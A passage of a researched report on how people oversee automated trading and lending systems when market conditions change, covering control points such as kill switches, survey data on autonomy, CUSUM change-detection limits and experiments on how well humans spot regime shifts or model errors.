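# Human oversight of automated trading and decision systems when conditions change

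## What does human oversight consist of, and what is a distribution shift?

Human oversight of an automated decision system consists of the ways people inside a firm approve, limit, watch, correct or stop software that trades, lends or sets prices. Some of this software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, but much of it relies on statistical models, which use past data to forecast, for example, the next price of a bond or a borrower's chance of default. Such a model works as long as the present resembles the data its builders used. A distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data the system now receives. Firms have people oversee the software partly because the law requires it, and partly because they hope someone will notice such a shift and step in.

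In this report, an overseer is anyone inside the firm who approves, monitors, overrides or stops the system, such as a trader, loan officer or risk manager. Regulators are not overseers in this sense because they supervise the firm from outside.

### Where people can act on an order or a loan

*AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body that promotes good practice in wholesale markets, works through an illustrative case. A currency dealer runs a system that quotes buying and selling prices to clients, and it has bought more euros than it wants to hold. Software gathers market prices, the dealer's positions, and text from news feeds, central banks and analysts. A large language model condenses the text into a score for market mood. Language models are slow for this market, so the dealer keeps their output several steps away from the trade. A second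 layer of models forecasts the exchange rate, compares the position with the risk the dealer accepts, and estimates what a sale would cost.

An execution algorithm then chooses the venue, timing and size of the order. It adjusts itself through reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Suppose it chooses a sale of two million euros. Automated checks compare the order with limits on position, size and price, and the order goes out.

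Nobody approves that order, but people influence it at other points, some of them months earlier. Before the models go live, validators test them and decide whether the firm may use them. FMSB asks at a minimum for reproducible outputs, meaning that the same inputs give the same output under equivalent conditions. Tests on past data cover only past conditions. In the currency case, the models also keep updating on live data, so the version that trades in June may differ from the one validators approved in March.

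Risk managers set the limits. A price collar, for example, restricts orders to a band around a reference price. Other limits cap the size of an order, the total position or the loss. A limit can be a soft block, which is a warning that the user can dismiss, or a hard block, which the user cannot dismiss. A soft block needs a person to read it, so when software generates the order, the firm has to decide whether the order waits for a person or goes through.

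The gateway checks in the currency case sit outside the AI models and apply regardless of what the models recommend. They are valuable in new conditions because a cap on order size works even when nobody knows why a forecast is wrong. But somebody set the cap in advance, probably for ordinary days. A cap on each order also lets through a thousand small orders that share the same mistake, until they reach the position limit.

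A firm can require a person to approve each order before it takes effect, which is called having a human in the loop. This suits large or unusual trades, where a minute's delay does little harm, but it would not work for streaming currency prices, which go out of date faster than anyone can read them. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

The person watching the system can override it, which means replacing or changing its output. For example, she might widen the gap between the buying and selling prices, or sell the euros by hand. She can also press a kill switch, which immediately stops one firm's or one system's trading. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows trading at a set threshold, such as a fall of a given percentage in a share index. Neither a kill switch nor a circuit breaker removes the underlying exposure,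 so the dealer still owns the euros after a kill switch stops trading.

Review is the last step in oversight. FMSB points out that reviewers can check afterwards whether a model's forecast was accurate, even where nobody can explain why the model produced it. The lessons from that review help with the next order.

A loan application passes through similar points more slowly. Software collects the applicant's income and credit history, estimates the probability of default, compares it with a cut-off, and then approves, declines or refers the case to a loan officer. People have already validated the model and chosen the cut-off, and they may have capped total lending to a region or an industry. The loan officer who decides a referred case is in the loop. Colleagues who monitor approval rates and arrears across the whole loan book are on the loop. They can override single decisions, in either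 direction, or suspend a product. Auditors later review a sample of files. The lender has hours or days for each decision, where the dealer has fractions of a second, but may not learn for a year that a loan is bad.

### How much firms leave to people

The newest broad survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, have run among UK firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI. Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out a chain of steps by themselves. Most of those agents support decisions that humans make and execute, and only 2% of the firms, or about two, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England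 And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, approve customer outcomes or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The answers are self-reported, and the firms are not a representative sample of the sector.

The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also reports a figure of 2%, but this is the share of AI use cases, not of firms, with fully autonomous decision-making. The matching figures therefore don't show that nothing changed in two years. In the 2024 survey of 118 firms, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system decides a range of cases by itself and people handle the critical or ambiguous ones. The referred loan is an example. This arrangement has a weakness in new conditions, because the software usually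 decides which cases go to people, and a case can be unlike anything in the training data without falling near the cut-off.

These numbers don't measure how much trading happens without human approval, because they count only AI, and much automation is older and simpler than what firms now call AI. FMSB reported that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. It also reported that no AI model that influences prices or trades is fully autonomous, and that most such models supply inputs, such as a volume forecast or a measure of liquidity, to larger conventional systems. Both statements can be true because FMSB doesn't count a system as fully autonomous if human traders supervise it and can interrupt it, even if it sends every order unaided. In the terms used above, people in electronic trading are mostly on the loop.

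The review is based on discussions with practitioners from FMSB's own member firms and gives no counts, so it is better evidence of how the industry describes its controls than of how well they work. Other accounts agree with it, but not all are independent. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, citing the FMSB review. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, describes uneven uptake, with some firms using AI in portfolio management and algorithmic trading.

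JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times. A firm with such a ban can still use conventional algorithms that trade all day without a person approving each trade.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) put the use of AI for credit risk modelling at 54%, well behind process automation at 79%. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reported a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, the gradual departure of live data or model performance from what the builders measured, and 42% had no defined kill switch for a model that crosses preset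 boundaries. The software companies SAS and Microsoft took part in producing the survey, and both sell AI products to banks, so they have an interest in showing a wide gap between banks' ambitions and their controls. However, Legal 500 noted a similar pattern in the UK answers, where controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring and review afterwards, when conditions shift.

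Breeden doubted that firms could realistically keep a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes. If she is right, oversight will depend more on people monitoring the agents and on limits set in advance.

### What changes when conditions change

Write x for the inputs to a model and y for the outcome it forecasts. For a loan, x might be income, debts and payment history, and y whether the borrower defaults. The data follow a joint distribution that splits into two parts:

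P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is, given the input. A model that forecasts defaults estimates P(y | x), and its builders fit it to cases drawn from the old P(x).

The first kind of shift is covariate shift, in which only P(x) changes. For example, a dealer estimates its trading costs from years in which a currency moved by half a percent on a typical day, and then the currency starts to move by three percent. The relationship between volatility and cost may be unchanged, but the old data include hardly any such days, so the model has to extrapolate. Similarly, a bank that built its lending model on salaried employees launches an app and attracts freelancers with irregular incomes. Each freelancer may be as likely to repay as an identical freelancer was five years ago, but the bank's data included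 few of them.

A change in P(y | x), or concept drift, is harder to see because the inputs can look normal. Many investors hold government bonds as a hedge because they expect bonds to gain value when shares fall. That held through long stretches of low inflation, but in 2022, as inflation and interest rates rose, shares and bonds fell together. Here x is the fall in shares and y is the return on bonds. Shares had fallen before, but the bond returns that accompanied a fall had changed.

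A lending example with invented numbers shows what this costs. A bank lends £10,000 for a year, earns £600 after its own funding costs if the borrower repays, and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults. Applicants with a certain profile used to default 4% of the time, so the expected profit was 0.96 × £600 − 0.04 × £6,000 = £336 per loan. After energy bills double, applicants with the same profile default 12% of the time, and the expected result becomes 0.88 × £600 − 0.12 × £6,000 = −£192 per loan. The applications look the same to the loan officer as last year's, and the model still predicts a 4% default rate.

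The systems can also cause the change themselves. The distribution then depends on the software that firms are running and can be written as P_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the settings of the systems in use. In a second illustrative case from FMSB, two dealers each deploy a reinforcement-learning agent to make markets in corporate bonds. One agent's trades push the price. The agent treats the movement as a market signal and trades faster in the same direction, which pushes the price again. If the two agents have similar strategies, they may also pull their quotes at the same moment and make a small disturbance larger. The case is hypothetical, and FMSB wrote that it had not observed such autonomy in practice.

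The same thing happens more slowly in lending. A lender's model marks a group of borrowers as risky, the lender charges them more, and the higher payments drive some of them into default. The new data then appear to confirm the model. The lender also never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid.

Traders and economists often talk about regimes instead. A regime is a period in which market returns, volatility and correlations follow roughly stable patterns. One example is the years of low inflation when bonds cushioned falls in shares. A change of regime usually alters P(x) and P(y | x) together. This happened in 2022, when interest rates rose above anything in the recent data and bonds no longer cushioned falls in shares. Regimes have no official start or end, so analysts infer them from the data, generally with some delay.

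### Recognise, choose, act

For oversight to help in new conditions, an overseer has to do three things: recognise the change, choose a better action than the system's, and act in time. Each depends on the one before, so the chance of a useful intervention is a product:

P(help) = P(recognise) × P(choose well | recognised) × P(in time | recognised and chosen well)

If each step has a 70% chance of success, the intervention succeeds about 34% of the time. The formula leaves out cases where an overseer stops a system for the wrong reason but stopping it turns out to be right. It also leaves out the harm from false alarms, when someone overrides a model that was still correct.

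How hard it is to recognize a shift depends on what has changed. Unusual inputs can trigger an alert. A change in P(y | x) may be undetectable until outcomes arrive, which in the loan example means waiting for defaults. When the system causes the change, the overseer has to work out that the firm's own trades caused the price movement on the screen.

A trader who recognises a change must still decide how to respond. If she sees that bonds no longer offset shares, she could sell the bonds, sell the shares, shrink both positions or wait. She has little experience of the new conditions, just as the model has little data on them. Stopping can also cause harm. A dealer that presses the kill switch protects itself but leaves its clients without quotes, and if several dealers do so together, they cause the withdrawal of liquidity that FMSB describes in its bond case.

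Time varies the most of the three. A loan officer can think overnight, while a currency trader's algorithm may reach its position limit before she finishes reading the alert. Authority also matters, since an overseer who must call a superior before using the kill switch has less time to act.

Some real failures show how well people intervene but give very little evidence about whether they can recognise a distribution shift. When a trader types an extra zero, or a software update sends out unintended orders, someone has to stop the orders fast and decide what to do with the resulting position. But conditions have not changed, and anyone who looks at the order can see that it is wrong. Simulations can supply some of the missing evidence, because the experimenter knows exactly when conditions changed, though the participants do not have their own firm's money at stake.

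## How quickly can anyone tell that market conditions have changed?

When a trading strategy loses money for three months, it may have stopped working or just been unlucky, and the returns can look the same either way. An overseer who waits for more data risks further losses, while one who acts on little data will often switch off a strategy that still works. Statisticians study this problem as sequential change detection, in which observations arrive one at a time and someone must decide after each one whether to raise an alarm. For simple cases, they have calculated the shortest delay any method can achieve, and this limit also applies to a trader looking at the same returns.

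### The CUSUM test

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The user describes two sets of conditions in advance, the old and the new. Each observation x then gets a score:

g = ln(likelihood of x under the new conditions / likelihood of x under the old conditions)

The score is positive when x fits the new conditions better. The test adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

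C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + g)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, h. Without the floor at zero, years of good returns would build up a large negative total, and bad returns would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could go off.

A strategy's Sharpe ratio, S, is its yearly return above cash divided by its yearly volatility. A strategy with S = 1 and a volatility of 16% a year, or about 1% a day, should earn about 0.063% a day above cash. A test for whether that average has dropped to zero can keep a running total of daily scores, which is reset to zero whenever it would go negative. If returns are normally distributed, a day's score is g = m(m/2 − x), where x is the day's return in daily standard deviations and m = 0.063 is its old average. A 1% loss adds 0.065 to the total and a 1% gain subtracts 0.061. Two such losses followed by one gain leave the total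 at about 0.07, and two more gains bring it back to zero. With the alarm threshold of 2.09 used below, it would take more than thirty 1% losses in a row, starting from zero, to set off the alarm.

If someone watches a healthy strategy for long enough, it will have a run of luck bad enough to reach the threshold. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) explains that because a false alarm is almost certain eventually, users limit how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever having one. The limit is usually written as γ, the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. Raising the threshold increases γ but also lengthens the delay in detecting a real change.

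Gary Lorden turned this trade-off into a precise criterion in 1971. Among all rules with an average time to a false alarm of at least γ, the best one has the shortest average delay in the worst case. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when its running total is zero. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) covers Brownian motion, the continuous random walk that finance textbooks use for returns. CUSUM is optimal in that model under Lorden's criterion, so nobody who sees only the returns can do better.

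### A strategy stops working

Suppose the Sharpe ratio drops from S to zero overnight. With time in years, the two averages are:

Mean time to a false alarm = (2/S²)(e^h − h − 1)

Mean delay = (2/S²)(e^−h + h − 1)

Ramtin and colleagues state these formulas for a drift that appears, but the problem is symmetric, so they also apply to a drift that disappears. For S = 1 and one false alarm in ten years, the first formula requires e^h − h − 1 = 5, which gives a threshold of h ≈ 2.09. The second then gives a delay of 2 × (0.12 + 2.09 − 1), or about 2.4 years. For S = 3, an exceptional strategy, the threshold is about 3.91 and the delay is about 8 months.

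| Sharpe ratio before the drop | Mean delay with one false alarm in ten years | Mean delay with one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 9 months |
| 1 | 2.4 years | 7 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 3 months |

The delays are long because the returns contain so little evidence. Once a strategy with S = 1 has failed, its CUSUM total drifts upwards by 0.5 a year on average, while the noise in a year has a standard deviation of 1. Checking the returns more often would not help, because the formulas already assume continuous monitoring.

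A firm can accept more false alarms, but they add up across strategies. A manager with twenty independent strategies and one false alarm a year on each would get a false alarm every two or three weeks. The alarm is also less informative for weak strategies. With S = 0.5 and one false alarm a year, it goes off nine months after a real failure on average, compared with twelve months if nothing has happened. Ramtin and colleagues show that as S²γ shrinks towards zero, the delay approaches γ, and the alarm no longer separates a real change from chance.

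The money lost depends less on S than the delay does. If each strategy has a volatility of 10% a year and the firm accepts one false alarm in ten years, it misses expected returns of about 22%, 24% and 20% of capital before the alarm for the three rows of the table. The weak strategy's failure takes longest to detect, but the firm also loses the least each year from it. Ramtin and colleagues studied an adversary who exploits this tradeoff by choosing the size of the change. The adversary does the most total damage with a moderate change, one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ as the user tightens the limit on false alarms. A rival that has learned to anticipate a fund's orders might similarly gain more by taking a little for a long time than by taking a lot at once.

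All these figures assume that returns are normal and independent with constant volatility, that the user knows the old Sharpe ratio, and that the strategy fails suddenly and completely. Real returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, which produces extra false alarms. The old Sharpe ratio is an estimate, and often too high, because firms tend to launch the strategies that did best on past data. Many strategies also fade over several years as competitors copy them, which takes longer to detect than a sudden failure. Methods such as the one in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) estimate the new conditions from recent observations, so the user doesn't have to specify them in advance. This removes one of the assumptions but doesn't add to the evidence in the returns. However, the delays are for the worst case, so a change that comes when the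 total is already above zero is usually detected sooner.

### Volatility doubles

A change in volatility is much easier to detect, since the size of every price movement is evidence about it. Suppose one-minute returns have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which then doubles to 2σ. The score for each minute is:

g = (3/8)(x/σ)² − ln 2

A minute with no price movement subtracts 0.69 from the total, and a move of three old standard deviations adds 2.7. A single move of six old standard deviations would set off the alarm at the threshold below.

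After the change, the average score per minute equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how much evidence a typical observation gives for the new conditions over the old. Here KL = ½(4 − 1 − ln 4) ≈ 0.81. For one false alarm per trading year, γ is 252 days of 390 minutes, or 98,280 minutes. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, so a threshold of ln γ ≈ 11.5 is enough to meet the limit. If the total has to climb 11.5 at an average of 0.81 a minute, the delay is:

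ln(γ)/KL ≈ 11.5/0.81 ≈ 14 minutes

This first-order approximation leaves out, for example, how far the last score carries the total past the threshold. It also works only when γ is long compared with the time a change takes to become detectable. The equivalent approximation for the strategy with S = 1 gives 4.6 years, nearly twice the exact answer.

A stricter limit on false alarms adds only minutes to the delay here because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. Allowing one false alarm a day would give a delay of about 7 minutes, and allowing one in ten years would give about 17. A minute of doubled volatility provides about as much evidence as 400 trading days of returns from the failed strategy. In practice, though, volatility rises around the market open and at scheduled announcements, so a test that used the same σ all day would raise the alarm on many ordinary mornings.

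### Crashes that last minutes or seconds

A fourteen-minute delay is longer than some crashes last. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) puts the length of the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 at five minutes. But larger changes are quicker to detect. If volatility rises fivefold, the KL divergence rises to about 10.4 per minute, and the same formula gives a delay of about one minute. In a violent crash, then, the overseer can tell almost at once that something is wrong, and most of the difficulty is in choosing a response and carrying it out in time.

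Some price movements end before a person can recognise them. Johnson and colleagues searched US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for movements of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds that consisted of at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, more than ten per trading day. Their two examples each lasted 25 milliseconds, and events of 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as events of 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a cue and react to it. Such an event would also be over before a one-minute return could be calculated.

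These spikes are still common. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used almost the same definition on 100 heavily traded US stocks and counted 526 spikes in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Even without the 492 that occurred on 28 January, the 2021 count is well above the 2014 count. The two studies cover different sets of stocks, so their totals don't show a trend since 2011.

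Researchers also disagree about what causes these price jumps. Johnson and colleagues propose that on timescales below about a second, humans no longer take part and many algorithms crowd into a few simple strategies. Henrichs and colleagues found that trading volume was often small when the price jumped and that the gap between buying and selling prices had already widened. They concluded that the jumps were mainly caused by a brief lack of orders, which any kind of trader can create by cancelling orders. Their explanation fits the order data better, though they had no access to the full order book and do not rule out other mechanisms.

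A sudden spike is not necessarily a distribution shift, since the market may behave exactly as before a minute later. In most of the events that Henrichs and colleagues studied, however, the price did not immediately return to its earlier level, so a trader who looks at her screen afterwards has to judge whether the new price reflects a real change in value. She does have some warning, because most spikes came just after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, and a day with several spikes tended to be followed by more. She can't stop a spike that lasts 25 milliseconds, but after a morning with several spikes she can place smaller orders the next morning.

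### How people respond to signs of change

The CUSUM delays are best-case limits, and people may do worse. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, ran three experiments with participants from the University of Chicago. A computer drew balls from an urn with more red balls than blue. Before each draw there was a fixed chance, q, that the computer would switch permanently to an urn with more blue balls than red. Participants knew q and the mix of balls in both urns, and they earned more for better answers.

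They therefore had all they needed for Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability. Let d be the number of times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. After a blue ball, the odds that the switch has happened become:

New odds = d × (old odds + q)/(1 − q)

A red ball means dividing the odds by d instead of multiplying them. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If blue makes up 60% of the blue urn and 40% of the red urn, and q is 5%, the odds rise to 0.08 and then to 0.20, which is a probability of 17%. If the shares are 90% and 10%, and q is 10%, the odds rise to 1 and then to 11, which is a probability of 92%. Someone who sees these two balls should therefore be doubtful in the first case and nearly certain in the second.

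In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each of ten draws, in 18 rounds that varied in how informative the balls were and how likely a switch was. They mostly changed their estimates too little. Under-reaction was greatest in the condition with the most informative balls and the most frequent switches, where a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. In the condition with the least informative balls and the rarest switches, the estimate should have risen by about 6 points and rose by about 2.

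Random error could produce part of that pattern, because someone whose correct answer is close to 100% can only err downwards. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 undergraduates sequences where the correct answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. The participants still gave too much weight to a run of blue balls and too little to the mix of balls in the urns and the chance of a switch, and 29 of the 32 leaned in the predicted direction.

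In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, a task closer to a trader's decision to stay in a position or leave it. They changed their predictions in 16.1% of cases and were right 64% of the time, while someone following Bayes' rule would have changed in 11.3% of cases and been right 69% of the time. The largest differences were in how much evidence the students needed before they first bet on blue. The true probability of a switch at that point was on average 11% when the balls were uninformative and switches were rare, but 90% when the balls were informative and switches were frequent.

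Massey and Wu call the explanation system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal in front of them, such as three blue balls in a row, and adjust too little for the system that produced it, meaning how informative each ball is and how often switches occur. As a result, they tend to over-react when signals are noisy and changes are rare, and to under-react when signals are precise and changes are frequent. The theory predicts only this difference between settings, not whether people will be too slow or too quick overall, and the first and third experiments had different overall results.

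The two trading examples can be placed on the same scale as the urns. A ball from the noisiest urns has a KL of 0.08, and one from the most precise urns has a KL of 1.76. A minute of doubled volatility falls between them, at 0.81. A day of returns from the failed strategy has a KL of only 0.002, about a fortieth of the figure for a ball from the noisiest urns. If system neglect carries over to trading, managers should be prone to drop sound strategies after a bad quarter and to hesitate over clear signals in markets that change often. But this extrapolates from experiments with students and coloured balls, and fund managers also have their own reasons to keep or drop a strategy.

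### Practice and profession

Later experiments found the same pattern in tasks closer to business decisions. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast from a series of past values. Participants over-reacted to their forecast errors when the series was stable and under-reacted when it was unstable, and the mistakes did more harm in the stable series. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) found a similar pattern in pricing decisions made ahead of a possible regime shift.

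Practice helps only a little. Massey and Wu had changed the urns after every round, which makes learning hard. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) instead kept each of 240 students in one setting for 20 rounds. After every round, the students found out exactly when the switch had happened, but they still earned 14.7% less than they would have by following Bayes' rule. Most of the improvement came in settings with very informative balls, and in the last four rounds, 40 of 48 comparisons between settings still matched the predictions of system neglect.

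Li and colleagues also show that the students could have come close to Bayes' rule by raising their estimate by a fixed amount after each blue ball, provided the amount was right. The right amount was 5 percentage points in the noisiest, most stable setting and 58 in the most precise, most unstable one. The students could learn it from experience only if what they learned in one round also held in the next, and in some settings it often didn't. Traders have a harder time than the students because nobody tells them afterwards on which day the regime changed.

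Professionals might still do better, but the evidence on them is indirect. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* compared trading-room staff at a large bank with students. According to an earlier version of the study, they looked at artificial price charts with either a positive or a negative trend. Participants were underconfident when they estimated probabilities and overconfident when they gave a range for the future price, so the form of the question can change which error appears. But each chart had one trend, so the task did not require anyone to notice a change. *How to Adapt to Changing Markets* had finance professionals and students play an investment game with a good and a bad market. It examined how experience and personality relate to investment, not how soon players recognise that the market has turned.

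### News, policy and one-off causes

A trader knows things that are not in the price series. If a central bank announces that it will stop holding its currency at a fixed rate, she can tell before the next price arrives that the old volatility no longer applies, which no test on past prices can do. Context can also prevent a false alarm. If a strategy lost money because one company in the portfolio faked its accounts, she can set that loss aside, while CUSUM would add it to the total.

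On 28 January 2021, 444 of the 492 spikes were in the shares of American Airlines. Henrichs and colleagues attribute the surge to a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet on a fall had to buy the shares back as the price rose. Someone who knew about the squeeze could have inferred that the disturbance was concentrated in a few stocks and might pass, whereas a market-wide count of spikes would have suggested something broader. However, this explanation comes from hindsight and doesn't show that any trader recognised the cause in time.

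Bayes' rule shows how much good information could help. With the noisiest urns and q = 5%, one blue ball raises the probability of a switch to 7%. If a reliable source first tells the participant that there is a 50% chance of a switch before that draw, the same ball raises the probability to 60%. A false rumour would have the same effect on anyone who believed it. Context therefore shortens the delay only if the overseer can tell which news matters. Automated systems can use context too. In FMSB's currency case, a language model already turns news and central bank statements into an input for the trading system.

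These experiments do not show whether context speeds up recognition, because the participants saw only coloured balls, past values or artificial charts. A direct test would give some traders both news and prices and others only prices, then change the conditions at a time known only to the experimenter.

Having plenty of context does not always help people recognize a change. Massey and Wu give the example of the bicycle maker Schwinn, whose managers saw demand for mountain bikes surge in the late 1970s but took it for a fad. Their slow response lost the company its lead in the American market and contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. Massey and Wu also suggest that people with a stake in the old regime may be slower to accept that it has ended. A trader whose bonus depends on a strategy has such a stake, and she can usually attribute a bad month to a one-off cause.

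## Do people notice when a model is wrong on unfamiliar cases?

A loan officer who sees a model's forecast for one applicant only has to decide whether to believe it, a narrower task than a manager's job of watching returns for a sign that conditions have changed. If the applicant is unlike anyone in the model's training data, the officer might notice and give the forecast less weight. Researchers can test this by training a model on one part of a dataset and showing people cases from the other part. They call cases that resemble the training data in-distribution and the others out-of-distribution. Below, "familiar" and "unfamiliar" mean familiar or unfamiliar to the model.

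### Young defendants and short biographies

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports three such experiments. In two, participants read seven facts about a defendant, such as age and prior arrests, and predicted whether the person would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose one of five professions. The researchers trained simple linear models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the experiment, or only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones, which were younger defendants or shorter biographies.

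Each task had 1,296 crowd workers, split into six groups. Three groups saw the model's prediction while they decided. Of the three that did not, one had no help from the model even in training, and its results give the accuracy of people alone.

| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of pretrial release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
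| Reoffending within two years | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two tasks. On familiar cases, every group did significantly worse than the model. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller in almost every comparison, but no group did significantly better than the model, and in the profession task every group still did significantly worse.

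A smaller gap doesn't show that anyone noticed anything. In a yes-or-no task, overriding a wrong prediction gains a correct answer and overriding a right one loses a correct answer:

Team accuracy − model accuracy = P(override and model wrong) − P(override and model right)

Suppose someone overrides 30% of the pretrial predictions at random. On familiar cases, where the model is right 68.4% of the time, this lowers accuracy by 0.30 × (0.684 − 0.316), or 11 percentage points. On unfamiliar cases, where the model is right 55% of the time, it lowers accuracy by 0.30 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 3 points. Random overrides do less damage after a shift because fewer of the model's predictions are correct.

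Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how often people's answers matched the model's. In the two tasks about defendants, agreement was about ten points lower on unfamiliar cases, and in the pretrial task people were less likely to share the model's mistakes. They took this as a sign that people may recognise when the model is more likely to be wrong. However, agreement also fell among people who never saw the predictions and so can't have been reacting to the model. Their own views of young defendants differed more from its output. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that saw the predictions showed no significant drop.

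Agreement with a model's advice is a poor measure of reliance on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first judgement matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. A better test is to record her answer before showing her the model's, then count how often she keeps a correct answer when the model is wrong.

Liu and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, which makes the comparison between groups cleaner. On unfamiliar pretrial cases, people who saw the model's predictions made the same mistakes as the model significantly more often than people who worked without its help. The predictions led people to some errors but must also have led them to some right answers, since overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

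### When people lean on the model more

In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more on the unfamiliar cases, though the difference was significant in only one group. Liu and colleagues suggest that a very short biography left people unsure, so they relied on the model. But people working alone were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, so if they felt less sure, they misjudged their own performance.

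Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied covariate shift and found that people relied more on the model when cases were unfamiliar. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), reviewing this result in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, say the participants did so because they thought their own performance was worse on those cases. This would be a bad habit for an overseer, because a shift gives her reason to doubt both herself and the model. If she doubts herself more, she relies more on the model just as it becomes less reliable.

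How people change their behaviour on unfamiliar cases seems to depend on the task, and they may not change it much. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied numerical forecasts, which a person can adjust by any amount. Suppose a model's estimate of the cost of a large trade is £2,000 too low on ordinary days and £20,000 too low on days unlike its training data. Someone who adds £11,000 every time will be wrong by £9,000 on both kinds of day. Participants in an online experiment made this sort of mistake, and those who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible forecast than those who saw only one kind.

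So people could correct the model fairly well when all the cases were unusual, but they had trouble telling from case to case how much to correct it. If that holds outside the laboratory, a change that affects every loan application at once may be easier to handle than occasional unusual applications among normal ones.

### Noisy photographs

People did much better with photographs. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 crowd workers to sort 256 distorted images into 16 categories, such as dog, clock and truck. Workers had a model's help on 192 of the images. The model was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate, depending on the group.

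All three groups did better with a model's help than without it. The group with the weakest model also beat that model, so its members must have rejected many of its wrong answers. Accuracy in all three groups came close to a ceiling that counts an image as correct if either the person or the model would have got it right alone. Nobody could reach that ceiling deliberately, because that requires knowing in advance who is right.

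Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference from earlier studies. Everyone is an expert at recognising dogs and clocks. Participants had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think again. They also learned the correct answer after every image, so they could see where the model tended to fail. Liu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, scored only about ten points better than guessing on familiar defendants and learned the true outcome for at most six training examples.

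However, the photographs did not involve a true distribution shift, because the researchers had trained all three models on every level of distortion in the test. The screen also showed the model's confidence in each category, which was a useful guide because training had covered those conditions. After a shift, a model can be both confident and wrong. The experiment shows that people can override a model well if they can judge the case themselves, but it doesn't test whether they can tell when a case is unlike the model's training data.

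Some of a trader's knowledge goes out of date along with the model, whereas knowledge of what a dog looks like stays accurate from year to year.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people without feedback on a model's performance judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. A loan officer who waits a year to see which loans default might do the same. If she and the model both learned from years of low interest rates, they will agree on many applications, so she may trust it more.

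### Automation bias, neglect and effort

An experiment with radiologists found nearly the opposite of automation bias, the usual worry about human overseers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. A panel of five senior radiologists supplied the benchmark diagnoses.

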